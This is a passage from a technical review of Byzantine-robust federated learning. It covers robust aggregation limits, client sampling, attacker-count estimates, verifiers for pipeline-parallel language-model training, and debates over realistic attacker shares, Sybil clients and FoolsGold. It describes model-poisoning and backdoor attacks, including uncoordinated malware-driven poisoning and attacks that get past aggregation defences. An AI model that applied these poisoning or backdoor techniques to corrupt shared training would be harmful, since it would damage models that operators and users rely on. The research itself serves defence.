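To look for an early breakdown in practice, Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit. Between one and nine malicious workers joined them and sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server first applied nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it. It then combined the mixed updates using the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates).

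All four combinations failed when about a quarter of the workers were malicious. Allouah and colleagues write in one place that training failed once the share exceeded a quarter, and in another that it failed even before that point. Three attackers among 13 workers are 23 per cent, and four among 14 are 29 per cent.

A limit of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$, but the experiment did not measure $B$ independently. A related comparison searched only values of $B$ for which the malicious share stayed within the limit. The experiment therefore confirms that robust training can fail when the malicious share is far below one half, but it does not confirm that the formula predicts the share at which training fails. Heterogeneity does not always cause such a failure. In a regression task with seven honest workers, each holding a single data point, training still succeeded with three malicious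 workers under four attacks.

### Noise fades with averaging, but heterogeneity does not

Honest gradients also differ by chance, because each client computes its gradient on a small random batch. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the theory to this noise. If its variance is at most $\sigma^2$, the average squared gradient settles at a level of the order of

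$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

instead of falling to zero. Clients can remove the $\sigma^2$ by sending momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient alone. This works because random noise cancels over many rounds. The difference between a children's hospital and a geriatric one does not, so the $G^2$ stays.

Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both versions, so in the worst case longer training cannot push the error below this level, and no tighter guarantee can be proved. With four attackers among 20 clients and the best possible coefficient, $\kappa=1/3$, the heterogeneity term is $G^2/3$ if $B^2=0$ and $G^2$ if $B^2=2$, the same threefold increase as in the earlier bound.

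Momentum only helps if clients take part often enough to build up an average, and most phones do not. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) show in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that extra local steps within a round can partly replace it. If each client takes ten local steps instead of one, and shortens the steps to match, the lasting error due to noise falls by a factor of about ten. The error due to heterogeneity again does not change.

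### Malicious majorities in sampled rounds

If a share $q$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random, the probability of a malicious majority is

$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom nj q^j(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

For $q=0.3$ and $n=10$, malicious clients are a majority in about 4.7 per cent of rounds. Rounds with six malicious clients contribute 3.7 percentage points, those with seven contribute 0.9, and those with eight or more contribute less than 0.2. A further 10.3 per cent of rounds have five malicious clients and five honest ones, and a tie also rules out any guarantee.

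With 50 clients, the sum runs from 26 to 50, and the probability of a malicious majority is about 0.09 per cent, or one round in 1,070. But over 500 rounds of training, sampling ten clients per round produces about 24 malicious majorities on average, and sampling 50 still gives a 37 per cent chance of at least one.

In such a round the attackers can control the aggregate. Honest clients may repair the damage later, but one cannot assume this when proving a theorem that covers any attack. Allouah and colleagues therefore worked out in 2024 how many clients the server must sample to avoid these rounds altogether.

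Suppose the server plans for at most $\hat f$ malicious clients in each sample of $n$, and training lasts $T$ rounds. The plan holds in every round with probability at least $p$ if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\frac{T}{1-p}}{D\!\left(\frac{\hat f}{n},\,q\right)},\qquad D(a,q)=a\ln\frac aq+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

$D$ measures how far the malicious share of a sample would have to stray from the share in the population. (If the formula gives more clients than exist, the server samples them all.) For some $\hat f$ below $n/2$ to satisfy this, it is enough that $n$ is at least

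$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{D\!\left(\frac12,\,q\right)}\right\rceil+2 .$$

As $q$ approaches one half, $D(\tfrac12,q)$ approaches zero and the required sample grows without limit. Allouah and colleagues also give a second, larger sample size, beyond which the lasting error has the same order of magnitude as if every client took part. The formulas give these values for 500 rounds and a 99 per cent chance of success:

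| Malicious share of the population | Sample that secures an honest majority in every round | Sample beyond which the order of the error stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The value in the last column is higher for 10 per cent than for 20 per cent because the error to match is smaller, and only a large sample reliably stays close to such a low share.

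The formulas somewhat overestimate how many clients the server needs to sample per round. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training on handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 per round, about half the 57 given in the table. With 15 malicious clients out of 150, samples of 26 were enough over 500 rounds, and samples of 29 were enough over 1,500 rounds on a harder image task. Allouah and colleagues prove that the threshold exceeds the necessary sample size by at most a constant factor.

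Even so, to be safe with 26 clients, the server had to plan for 11 malicious ones, or 42 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the population was malicious. The smallest possible robustness coefficient worsens from $15/120=0.125$ when all 150 clients take part to $11/4=2.75$ for this sample. The analysis of sampling assumes $B=0$. If $B$ is positive, the limit $1/(2+B^2)$ also applies, and the largest tolerable $B^2$ falls from 8 with full participation to 0.36 with the sample, so sampling leaves the server able to tolerate much less heterogeneity.

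### Using earlier rounds to outvote a bad sample

A server can reuse what clients sent in earlier rounds instead of sampling more clients. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) proposes DeMoA, a method first released in 2025. The server stores one momentum vector for every client. In each round, the sampled clients replace their vectors, and the server shrinks the others slightly so that old information fades. It then applies a robust rule to all the stored vectors, not just the new ones.

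Suppose 300 of 1,000 clients are malicious and a draw of ten includes six of them. An ordinary robust rule would have only four honest updates out of ten. DeMoA has 700 honest vectors out of 1,000, so the malicious share is 30 per cent in every round, and clients send no more than before.

In image classification with 20 per cent of clients malicious and 10 per cent taking part in each round, DeMoA had the best accuracy, and existing methods failed. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the 2024 analysis requires sample sizes too large for efficient communication. They also object that, without momentum, an attacker can hide a small bias within the normal noise in every round and let it accumulate.

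DeMoA substitutes a stored vector for a new one, which works well only if the client took part fairly recently. A consortium of a few hundred organisations could meet this condition, but a keyboard app could not, because most of its phones never take part. The app's server would also have to store, for each phone, a vector as long as the model. Heterogeneity remains a problem too. The bound on DeMoA's convergence contains the factor $1/(1-60c\delta B^2)$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of the population and $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule, so the larger $B$ is, the smaller the malicious share at which this factor becomes infinite.

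An alternative method by Malinovsky and colleagues limits, or clips, the differences between successive gradients, so that even a malicious majority can do only bounded harm in a round. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the method survives rounds with a malicious majority, but it needs large batches or full gradients, which makes it inefficient for deep learning. Allouah and colleagues add that its analysis relies on occasional rounds in which every client takes part.

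### Guessing the number of attackers

Many robust rules need the number of malicious clients as an input, and the server has to guess it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the guess $\hat f$ differs from the true number $f$.

If the guess is too low, the guarantee can disappear, as in the earlier example of a trimmed mean that removed too few values. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size, even on problems that are otherwise easy to optimise.

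If the guess is too high, the rule still works, but its error grows. For $\hat f\ge f$, they prove that the robustness coefficient is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

In the earlier example, where clients send 0 or 1, a server that plans for $\hat f$ attackers must output 0 when $\hat f$ clients send 1, even if all of those clients are honest, so some error is unavoidable. Combining nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum keeps the error within a constant factor of this minimum, although the proven factor is as large as 84.

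With 20 clients and four attackers, the minimum coefficient is 0.33 if the server is set to tolerate four attackers, 0.6 if it is set for six and 1.29 if it is set for nine. By the same formula, the minimum for the earlier sample of 26 clients is 0.92, because the server is set to tolerate 11 malicious clients although a typical round has about three. If it were set for three, the minimum would be 0.15.

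Chen and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the images among 16 clients and used the trimmed mean. Either no client was malicious or four were, and the malicious ones sent random noise. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Attackers the server planned for | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
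|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With ten classes, random guessing achieves 10 per cent accuracy. There were four attackers, and underestimating that number by one lowered accuracy by at least 43 percentage points. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 points when clients had very different data and by 2 points when they had similar data. An operator who expects an attack should therefore choose a high estimate. However, the attack was crude, and a subtler one might do more harm when the estimate is correct or too high.

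### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

The columns without attackers show how much accuracy an operator loses by defending against attackers that are not present. Planning for seven attackers lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points when clients had similar data, but by 22 points, from 65.6 to 43.4 per cent, when they had very different data. In the latter case, planning for even one attacker lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

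For $f=0$, the formula gives a minimum coefficient of $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to Yang and colleagues. A plain average has a coefficient of zero here because it returns the honest mean exactly. The coordinate-wise median does not require the server to guess the number of attackers, but with 16 honest clients its coefficient is still $7/9$, the same as the minimum for a server that plans for seven attackers.

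When clients had very different data and the server planned for four attackers, the trimmed mean was more accurate with four attackers (54.6 per cent) than with none (48.5 per cent). This is probably because the attackers' random values were usually the most extreme, so the server discarded them instead of the honest values it would have discarded with no attackers.

This loss may fall unevenly across clients. A phone whose owner writes in a minority language, or a hospital with unusual patients, sends updates that look like outliers. Allouah and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that filtering can discard such minority perspectives, and described a trade-off between robustness and inclusion. The operator therefore has a reason not to assume the worst case, in which just under half of clients are malicious, particularly if its clients differ a lot and attackers are rare.

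### When every stage needs its own honest majority

All of these limits apply to a server that can compare complete updates from all the clients. In pipeline-parallel training, which lets people pool ordinary computers to train a large language model, no worker has the whole model. The model's layers are divided into a sequence of stages, and several workers run copies of each stage on different batches of data. Each worker passes its results, called activations, to the next stage and later passes gradients back.

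A false activation corrupts the input of every later stage, and honest workers in other stages cannot outvote the worker that sent it, because they compute something different. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) therefore places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage have sent and flags any worker whose output differs too much from that average. The method assumes that fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious, and needs a warm-up period in which all workers are honest.

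They tested it mainly on a language model with 600 million parameters, spread over 16 stages of eight workers. With two of the eight workers in each stage malicious and no verifiers, some attacks on activations raised the model's loss from 3.8 to between 7.7 and 11.8. With verifiers, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 under all the activation attacks. The verifiers missed some attacks on gradients, such as reversing a few signs, but these raised the loss to about 4.0 at most. With three of eight workers malicious and a mixture of attacks, the loss was 3.83.

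In these experiments Dolatabadi and colleagues fixed the number of malicious workers in each stage. In an open network the number would vary. If $S$ stages have $d$ workers each and workers join stages at random, they show that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\eta$ as long as the total number of malicious workers is at most

$$\frac{dS}{2}-S\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac S\eta}.$$

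Dividing by the total number of workers, $dS$, turns this into a limit on the malicious share:

$$\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(S/\eta)}{2d}} .$$

This limit follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the probability of a stage's malicious share exceeding its expected value by $t$ is at most $e^{-2dt^2}$. Allowing each stage a failure probability of $\eta/S$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root. For 16 stages and $\eta=0.01$, the limit is about 31 per cent with 100 workers per stage and 2 per cent with 16. With eight workers per stage, as in the main experiments, the limit is negative, so the lemma gives no guarantee.

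The exact binomial sum is less pessimistic. If each worker is malicious with probability 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 16 stages has four or more malicious workers out of eight is about 0.6 per cent. This chance rises to 8 per cent if the probability is 10 per cent, and to 86 per cent if it is 25 per cent. The chance stays below 1 per cent only if the malicious share is below a limit of between 5 and 6 per cent, about a tenth of the limit within a single stage.

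This calculation depends on random assignment. If attackers can choose which stage to join, four of them, or 3 per cent of the 128 workers, are enough to leave one stage without an honest majority.

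## The case that real attackers control far less than one per cent

The previous two sections covered how many malicious clients a training method can withstand. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues examined how many an attacker could obtain in production systems, which companies run for real users. They concluded that researchers had been studying attackers hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than any that a phone keyboard would face.

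"Back to the Drawing Board" proposes two ceilings for cross-device training. An attacker who poisons data could control at most about 0.1 per cent of the clients. An attacker who poisons the model could control at most about 0.01 per cent, because they have to break into each device they use. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20 to 50 per cent.

The ceilings come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, including a 2020 Google workshop. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they knew production systems well. But nobody had counted real attackers, so the ceilings are informed judgements.

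### What it costs to compromise phones

The leading attacks at the time assumed that up to 25 per cent of clients were malicious. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could get control of devices. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which means removing the operating system's restrictions. It could rent a botnet, a network of already hijacked devices. Or it could build its own botnet by compromising a popular app or software component and using it to exploit security holes.

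The attacker's malicious code would have to evade anti-malware scans and Android's tampering checks. The attacker might also need a team of engineers to keep the code working as the app changed. Such a team could earn more by stealing passwords, faking ad clicks or holding data to ransom.

The hardware alone would cost the following for a keyboard with a billion users:

| Share of clients | Phones | Cost at $25 each |
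|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 1% | 10 million | $250 million |
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |

A government or a large criminal group could probably afford the first two rows, so the ceilings are not absurdly low. It is hard to imagine anyone paying for the last row just to make a keyboard work less well.

However, the ceilings are percentages, so the cost of reaching them depends on how many users the app has. For an app with a million users, 1 per cent is 10,000 phones, or $250,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with as few as a thousand or so clients as cross-device, and for those 1 per cent is ten phones, or $250. The argument is convincing for Gboard but does not support the same percentages for a small app. It also depends on the operator keeping out fake accounts, which an attacker could otherwise use instead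 of buying phones.

Someone who works for the app's developer could more easily control ten per cent or more of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an insider could probably control the server too, which takes the case outside the usual threat model. Their argument does not cover an outsider who tampers with a software component that many apps use. That attacker might reach many phones without access to the server, but would still have to break through each phone's security to alter another app's training.

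### Accuracy with very few attackers

Real keyboard data is private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated production training with three public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people. The researchers split each person's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. CIFAR-10 contains the small photographs described earlier, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes.

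In the data poisoning attack, malicious clients hold large amounts of data with false labels. In the model poisoning attack, the attacker trains the model in reverse to increase its error, then scales the resulting update to the largest size the server's aggregation rule allows. A plain average has no size limit, so the attacker can multiply the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

Their introduction gives these results for plain averaging:

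| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in production, contrary to earlier claims that a single malicious client can stop it from working. The data poisoning results support their conclusion, with losses of two points or less even though each malicious client held at least 20,000 poisoned examples and honest clients averaged a few dozen.

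The model poisoning results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. On FEMNIST the error rate rose from 16.6 to 26.6 per cent, and on Purchase accuracy fell by nine points. The ten-point loss on FEMNIST is serious by the standard of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who argue in the same paper that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent would be significant for a production system, and that a competitor might pay for an attack to cause it.

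The size of the loss is also unclear. The introduction reports FEMNIST losses of ten points for model poisoning and two for data poisoning, but the results section reports about two and five. The set-up section lists an accuracy of 81.2 per cent for Purchase without an attack, lower than the 85.3 per cent the introduction reports under data poisoning. The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for a 2022 conference repeats the introduction's figures.

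### Why a tenth of a client matters

The datasets are split among so few clients that 0.01 per cent is 3.4 clients on FEMNIST, half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated these fractions.

The experiments may have given each selected client a 0.01 per cent chance of being malicious. A training run would then include an average of 2.5 malicious contributions for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1.25 for Purchase. About 8 per cent of runs on the first two datasets, and 29 per cent on Purchase, would have no attack. Alternatively, the experiments may have rounded the number of malicious clients up to one. On CIFAR-10, that client would be 0.1 per cent of the total, ten times the stated share, and would take part in about 25 of the 1,000 rounds.

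Either way, the results depend heavily on when the server first picks a malicious client. They report that one such client is enough to stop all further learning under plain averaging. They measure damage by the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round, so a model that learns well for 200 rounds and then collapses is still scored on its accuracy before the collapse. The 73.4 per cent therefore probably describes a model just before an attack destroyed it, not one that kept working under attack. An operator could recover that model only by saving earlier copies and noticing the collapse.

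This also means that the size of a round matters. If a share $q$ of a large population is malicious, a round of $n$ clients includes at least one attacker with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q=0.01$ per cent:

| Phones per round | Rounds that include an attacker | Average wait for the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 rounds |
| 500 | 4.9% | 21 rounds |
| 5,000 | 39% | 2.5 rounds |

The experiments used 25 to 50 clients per round, whereas the live keyboard tests used 500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds. With plain averaging, an attacker holding 0.01 per cent of phones would probably have ruined a model trained at that scale within the first few dozen rounds. In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, larger rounds also made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging but made no noticeable difference otherwise.

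With so few attackers, a very simple defence is sufficient, at least against the untargeted attacks tested, but plain averaging is still unsafe.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding limits the length of each update before the server averages them. The server chooses a threshold $\tau$ and replaces every update $u_i$ with

$$\tilde u_i = u_i\cdot\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|u_i\|}\right\}.$$

Any update longer than $\tau$ is shrunk to length $\tau$ without changing its direction, and shorter updates are left alone, so an attacker who multiplies an update by $10^{20}$ still can't make it count for more than one of length $\tau$.

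With equal weights, $f$ malicious clients in a round of $n$ can now contribute a vector of length at most $f\tau/n$ to the average. Since $f/n$ equals $q$ on average, their expected contribution is at most $q\tau$ per round, however large the round is. When $q$ is 0.01 per cent, this bound is one ten-thousandth of $\tau$, the longest step that the server allows a client. The attack now depends on the attacker's share of the population, which the cost argument limits, and no longer on getting one phone into one round.

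Under norm bounding, the attackers' influence grows with their number, and there is no breakdown point like the median's. Shejwalkar and colleagues list its theoretical robustness as "not established", but in their experiments it worked about as well as the rules with proven robustness. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. With 10 per cent malicious, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding, even though the trimmed mean's guarantee easily covers that share.

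In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients poisoning the model, norm bounding lost up to five points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. Small malicious updates can add up when the server shortens them instead of discarding them. Some production models train for that many rounds, but the attacker in this test controlled ten times as many clients as the ceiling allows.

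The main advantage of norm bounding is that it needs little computation. The server measures each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 updates. Norm bounding also did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10 it reached 86.6 per cent, the same as plain averaging, compared with 84.2 for the median, 81.1 for Bulyan and 46.9 for Krum. However, the server has to know the length of each update, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Having phones shorten their own updates would not stop an attacker who has taken over the software.

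Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest an even simpler defence against data poisoning, which is to cap how many examples each client may train on. More falsely labelled data produces a longer and more harmful update, so the cap limits both the update's length and its harm. A data poisoner leaves the training software intact, so that software can enforce the cap.

### When one hospital is already ten per cent

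Percentages this small are impossible in a group of ten hospitals, where a single malicious member is 10 per cent of the participants, a thousand times the ceiling for model poisoning on phones. Since every hospital normally takes part in every round, a malicious one could control the result of a plain average each time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore use a different argument for cross-silo training. Banks and hospitals sign contracts with one another and have professionals maintain their software. Members that colluded could be sued for breach of contract, and a member that hacked another could be prosecuted. An outside attacker would have to stay inside an organisation's systems throughout training and change how they work. They argue that the large data breaches in the news are short-lived and that the attackers only steal information. They conclude that model poisoning is not a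 practical threat in cross-silo training.

This argument is about how likely an attack is, and it does not limit the damage if one happens. In a small consortium, even one malicious member is a large share of the participants, such as 10% among ten hospitals. If the members think one of them might be compromised, they need the robust rules and proofs from the previous sections, which were designed for shares of this size. With one attacker among ten hospitals, those rules can still give a guarantee if the honest hospitals' data are not too different ($B^2<8$ in the earlier notation).

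A hospital's patients or a bank's customers could also supply false data without the organisation knowing. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this with 50 organisations, either spreading the malicious users evenly or concentrating them in a few organisations. Both had a negligible effect on accuracy, even with plain averaging. But attackers who concentrate on one organisation out of 50 corrupt only 2 per cent of the participants. If there were only ten hospitals, the same attack on one of them would corrupt 10 per cent.

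### Malware that needs no coordination

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept much of the cost argument but draw a different conclusion. They write that a successful attack typically needs about 20 per cent of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. Most model poisoning attacks also need these devices to exchange information to coordinate a harmful update. Mouri and colleagues agree that this is impractical, since the network would be expensive to maintain and firewalls might detect its traffic.

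Mouri and colleagues propose an attack in which the infected phones don't need to exchange messages. An attacker could spread malware through a malicious app, an unpatched security hole or a compromised software update. On each phone, the malware would wait for federated training to start, compute an honest update from the phone's own data, and then add a fixed harmful direction multiplied by a scaling factor. It would estimate that factor from the global models the phone has received. All the phones would push towards the same goal because they run the same program. Mouri and colleagues report that, in tests on six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

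This weakens one part of the 2021 argument. Malware can spread to another phone at almost no extra cost, so the price of $25 per device does not apply, and there is no central server whose loss would end the attack. But for a keyboard with a billion users, the attacker would still have to infect 200 million phones to reach 20 per cent, and the malware would have to defeat the operating system's protections and remain unnoticed on each one. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware such as Triada and Joker to show that silent infections happen, but these examples do not show that malware could reach a fifth of an app's users.

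The attack also assumes that each phone sees the global model in every round. In a large population, a phone may take part once or never, which would leave it little information for estimating the scaling factor.

Mouri and colleagues agree with the 2021 study that coordinated attacks are unrealistic in cross-silo training, where the participants are organisations. They argue that an attacker would have to breach several well-defended networks. However, an attack by one hospital out of ten needs no coordination.

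Other researchers have called much larger shares than the 2021 ceilings "practical". In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) designed an attack that uses only genuine, correctly labelled examples and trains on the ones that are hardest for the model. They allow up to 10 per cent of clients to be malicious and credit this limit to Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose own figure for data poisoning was a hundred times lower. Readers therefore have to check which percentage is meant when an attack is said to work under "production" settings.

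### A broader test in March 2026

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-examine the gap between research and practice with a wider range of data in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They repeat the argument that compromising devices is expensive, and object that many attack studies let malicious clients join every round or choose when to take part.

They calculate that, when the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of at least four malicious clients in a round. (The exact number is 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round.) They also put the probability of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, but that is the chance that one particular client is picked in all five. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance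 that each of five given rounds includes at least one of them is about 13 per cent.

Chen and colleagues experimented with 100 clients, ten per round, and made 1 to 10 per cent of the clients malicious, a range they took from earlier attack studies. The server used plain averaging with no defence. They justified this with a survey of 14 software platforms for federated learning. Eleven listed no protection against poisoning, and the other three offered Krum, Bulyan or both.

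The study tested six backdoor attacks on photographs, handwriting, film reviews, news articles, shopping records and hospital discharge records. Clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections in the "ideal" setting, while all three varied in the "practical" one. The study reported the attack success rate averaged over the last tenth of the rounds, rather than only its final value, and how much the rate fluctuated.

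In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical one, the results depended much more on the data:

- On the hospital records, only an attack called EdgeCase, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, worked consistently. Three others had much lower success rates at every malicious share.
- On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one malicious share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed. Model replacement, the attack from the first section, mostly failed.
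- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful, and success rates often fluctuated from round to round. The failure of model replacement is not surprising, since the attack depends on enlarging the malicious update, which Chen and colleagues excluded from their threat model.

These results do not isolate the effect of having fewer attackers, because Chen and colleagues' ideal and practical settings have the same malicious shares and differ in how varied the clients are. The results are also difficult to reproduce because they omit details such as the triggers, the target labels and how much of each malicious client's data was poisoned.

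They also do not test the ceilings from 2021. With 100 clients, even one malicious client is 1 per cent of the total, which is ten times the ceiling for data poisoning and a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning. That client would join about 50 of the 500 rounds and supply roughly a tenth of the average each time. In this respect the experiment resembles a large consortium more than a keyboard app, although Chen and colleagues present it as cross-device training.

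The 2026 study therefore narrows the 2021 conclusions without overturning them. It supports the general complaint that convenient assumptions make attacks look stronger and more reliable than they are. But it reports only on backdoors, leaving out its incomplete results on untargeted attacks, while Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They had already acknowledged, citing the EdgeCase attack, that simple data poisoning can plant a backdoor even when the server uses advanced defences. Their reassurance about small numbers of attackers therefore covers attacks that make a keyboard worse for everyone, provided the server limits the length of updates, but not backdoors that make it complete one particular sentence with an attacker's chosen word.

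## The case that attackers can outnumber honest clients, and the defences built for it

The estimate that attackers control far less than one per cent of clients depends on the cost of breaking into real phones. An attacker who can register new clients cheaply avoids that cost. Some researchers therefore argue that assuming any limit on the malicious share, even one half, is unsafe, and they have designed defences for systems in which most clients are malicious.

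### Creating clients instead of capturing them

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), John Douceur argued that no system can rule out such attacks in practice unless a central authority vouches for identities. A remote computer receives only messages, and one machine can send them under many names. The attacker can therefore choose how many entries it has in a median or a vote.

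If 1,000 honest clients train a model that anyone may join, an attacker needs 1,001 fake clients for a majority, and could run them on emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer. Among the billion users of a popular keyboard, those 1,001 clients would make up about 0.0001 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest in small systems with open enrolment. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives attacks using fake clients, known as Sybil attacks, as its reason for studying malicious majorities.

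Attackers do create fake accounts in large numbers on social networks. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014) examined 650,000 of them on Renren, a Chinese social network. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) describes a defence that looks for new fake accounts that got past the checks at registration. Neither paper counts clients in federated learning, where a fake account also has to run the training software and wait for the server to select it.

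### The source of the 90 per cent figure

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *FedGuard* that attackers can easily control many devices, and that in certain mobile operating systems "more than 90% of registered accounts may already be compromised". They use this to justify tests in which up to 90 per cent of clients are malicious.

They cite *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduces Ianus, a system that uses suspicious registration patterns to detect fake accounts on WeChat, a social network and messaging app. Ianus flags about 400,000 of every million new accounts each day. WeChat's security team checked flagged accounts by hand and found that over 96 per cent were fake, so at least 38 per cent of new registrations were fake.

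Yuan and colleagues' summary of their results does not include a 90 per cent figure. Their 40 per cent is a share of each day's new registrations, which is different from what Jiang and colleagues describe. The share among all existing accounts depends on how quickly WeChat deletes the fakes. The accounts are also fake rather than compromised, so no attacker has taken control of a real user's phone. The 90 per cent may refer to a narrow group, such as registrations from one unusual version of an operating system, since Ianus relies on abnormal patterns of this kind. Even then, it would not describe the users of a whole platform.

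The WeChat study is good evidence that attackers register fake accounts on an enormous scale when it is profitable, but it does little to support the claim that nine in ten clients in a round of training would be malicious.

### Attestation, and malware on real phones

A provider that finds millions of fake accounts among its users should stop them from taking part before it turns to robust aggregation. One way is attestation, in which a phone's hardware or operating system confirms to the server that the device is genuine and is running the unmodified app. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports that Google's production system already used Android's version of this in 2019. Attestation provides the central authority that Douceur argued was necessary.

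Attestation can confirm that a phone is real, but not that a real person typed the text on it, so an attacker can still control many clients by buying real phones. Some federated systems also run on sensors, home computers or browsers that may have no reliable way to attest. Still, attestation makes each client cost money again, which restores the argument that an attacker could afford only a small share of a large population.

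Mouri and colleagues reach a similar view of fake clients from the attacker's side. They accept that emulators make such clients cheap, but note that client verification may detect them. They consider malware on real phones a more realistic way to control a large share of clients, because each infected phone belongs to a genuine user.

Their experiments, though, use malicious minorities of 1 to 30 per cent of clients. At 5 per cent, one version of their attack defeated five defences on images of handwritten digits, while the earlier attacks needed 20 per cent to be as effective. Their argument, if correct, is a reason to worry about defences that fail when well under half of clients are malicious. For attackers to become a majority in the same way, malware would have to infect more than half of an app's users.

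A malicious majority is most plausible where anyone can join and nobody checks identities. Whether fake clients with no real data could do much harm there is a separate question.

### FoolsGold and the similarity of fake clients

Any defence against a malicious majority has to get around the impossibility proof, in which the server receives the same messages whichever of two groups of clients is honest. A defence can assume something about how honest clients behave, use information from outside the clients' messages, or aim for a weaker goal than a single good model.

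Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed FoolsGold in 2018 as a defence against Sybil attacks. They assumed that fake clients working for one attacker push the model in the same direction, while honest clients' updates differ because their data differ. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, whereas Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours.

The server adds up each client's past updates to get a vector $H_i$. In simplified form, it then gives the client the weight

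$$a_i = 1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(H_i,H_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the highest cosine is 0.3 for an honest client and 0.99 for a fake one. Their weights are 0.7 and 0.01. A further step stretches the scale so that very low weights become zero, since otherwise an attacker could make up for low weights with more clients. The method needs no limit on the number of fake clients.

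A lone attacker resembles no other client, so FoolsGold gives it a high weight. Honest clients with similar data may look like fakes. In the two-camp example, the members of each camp agree perfectly, so FoolsGold would give both camps low weights.

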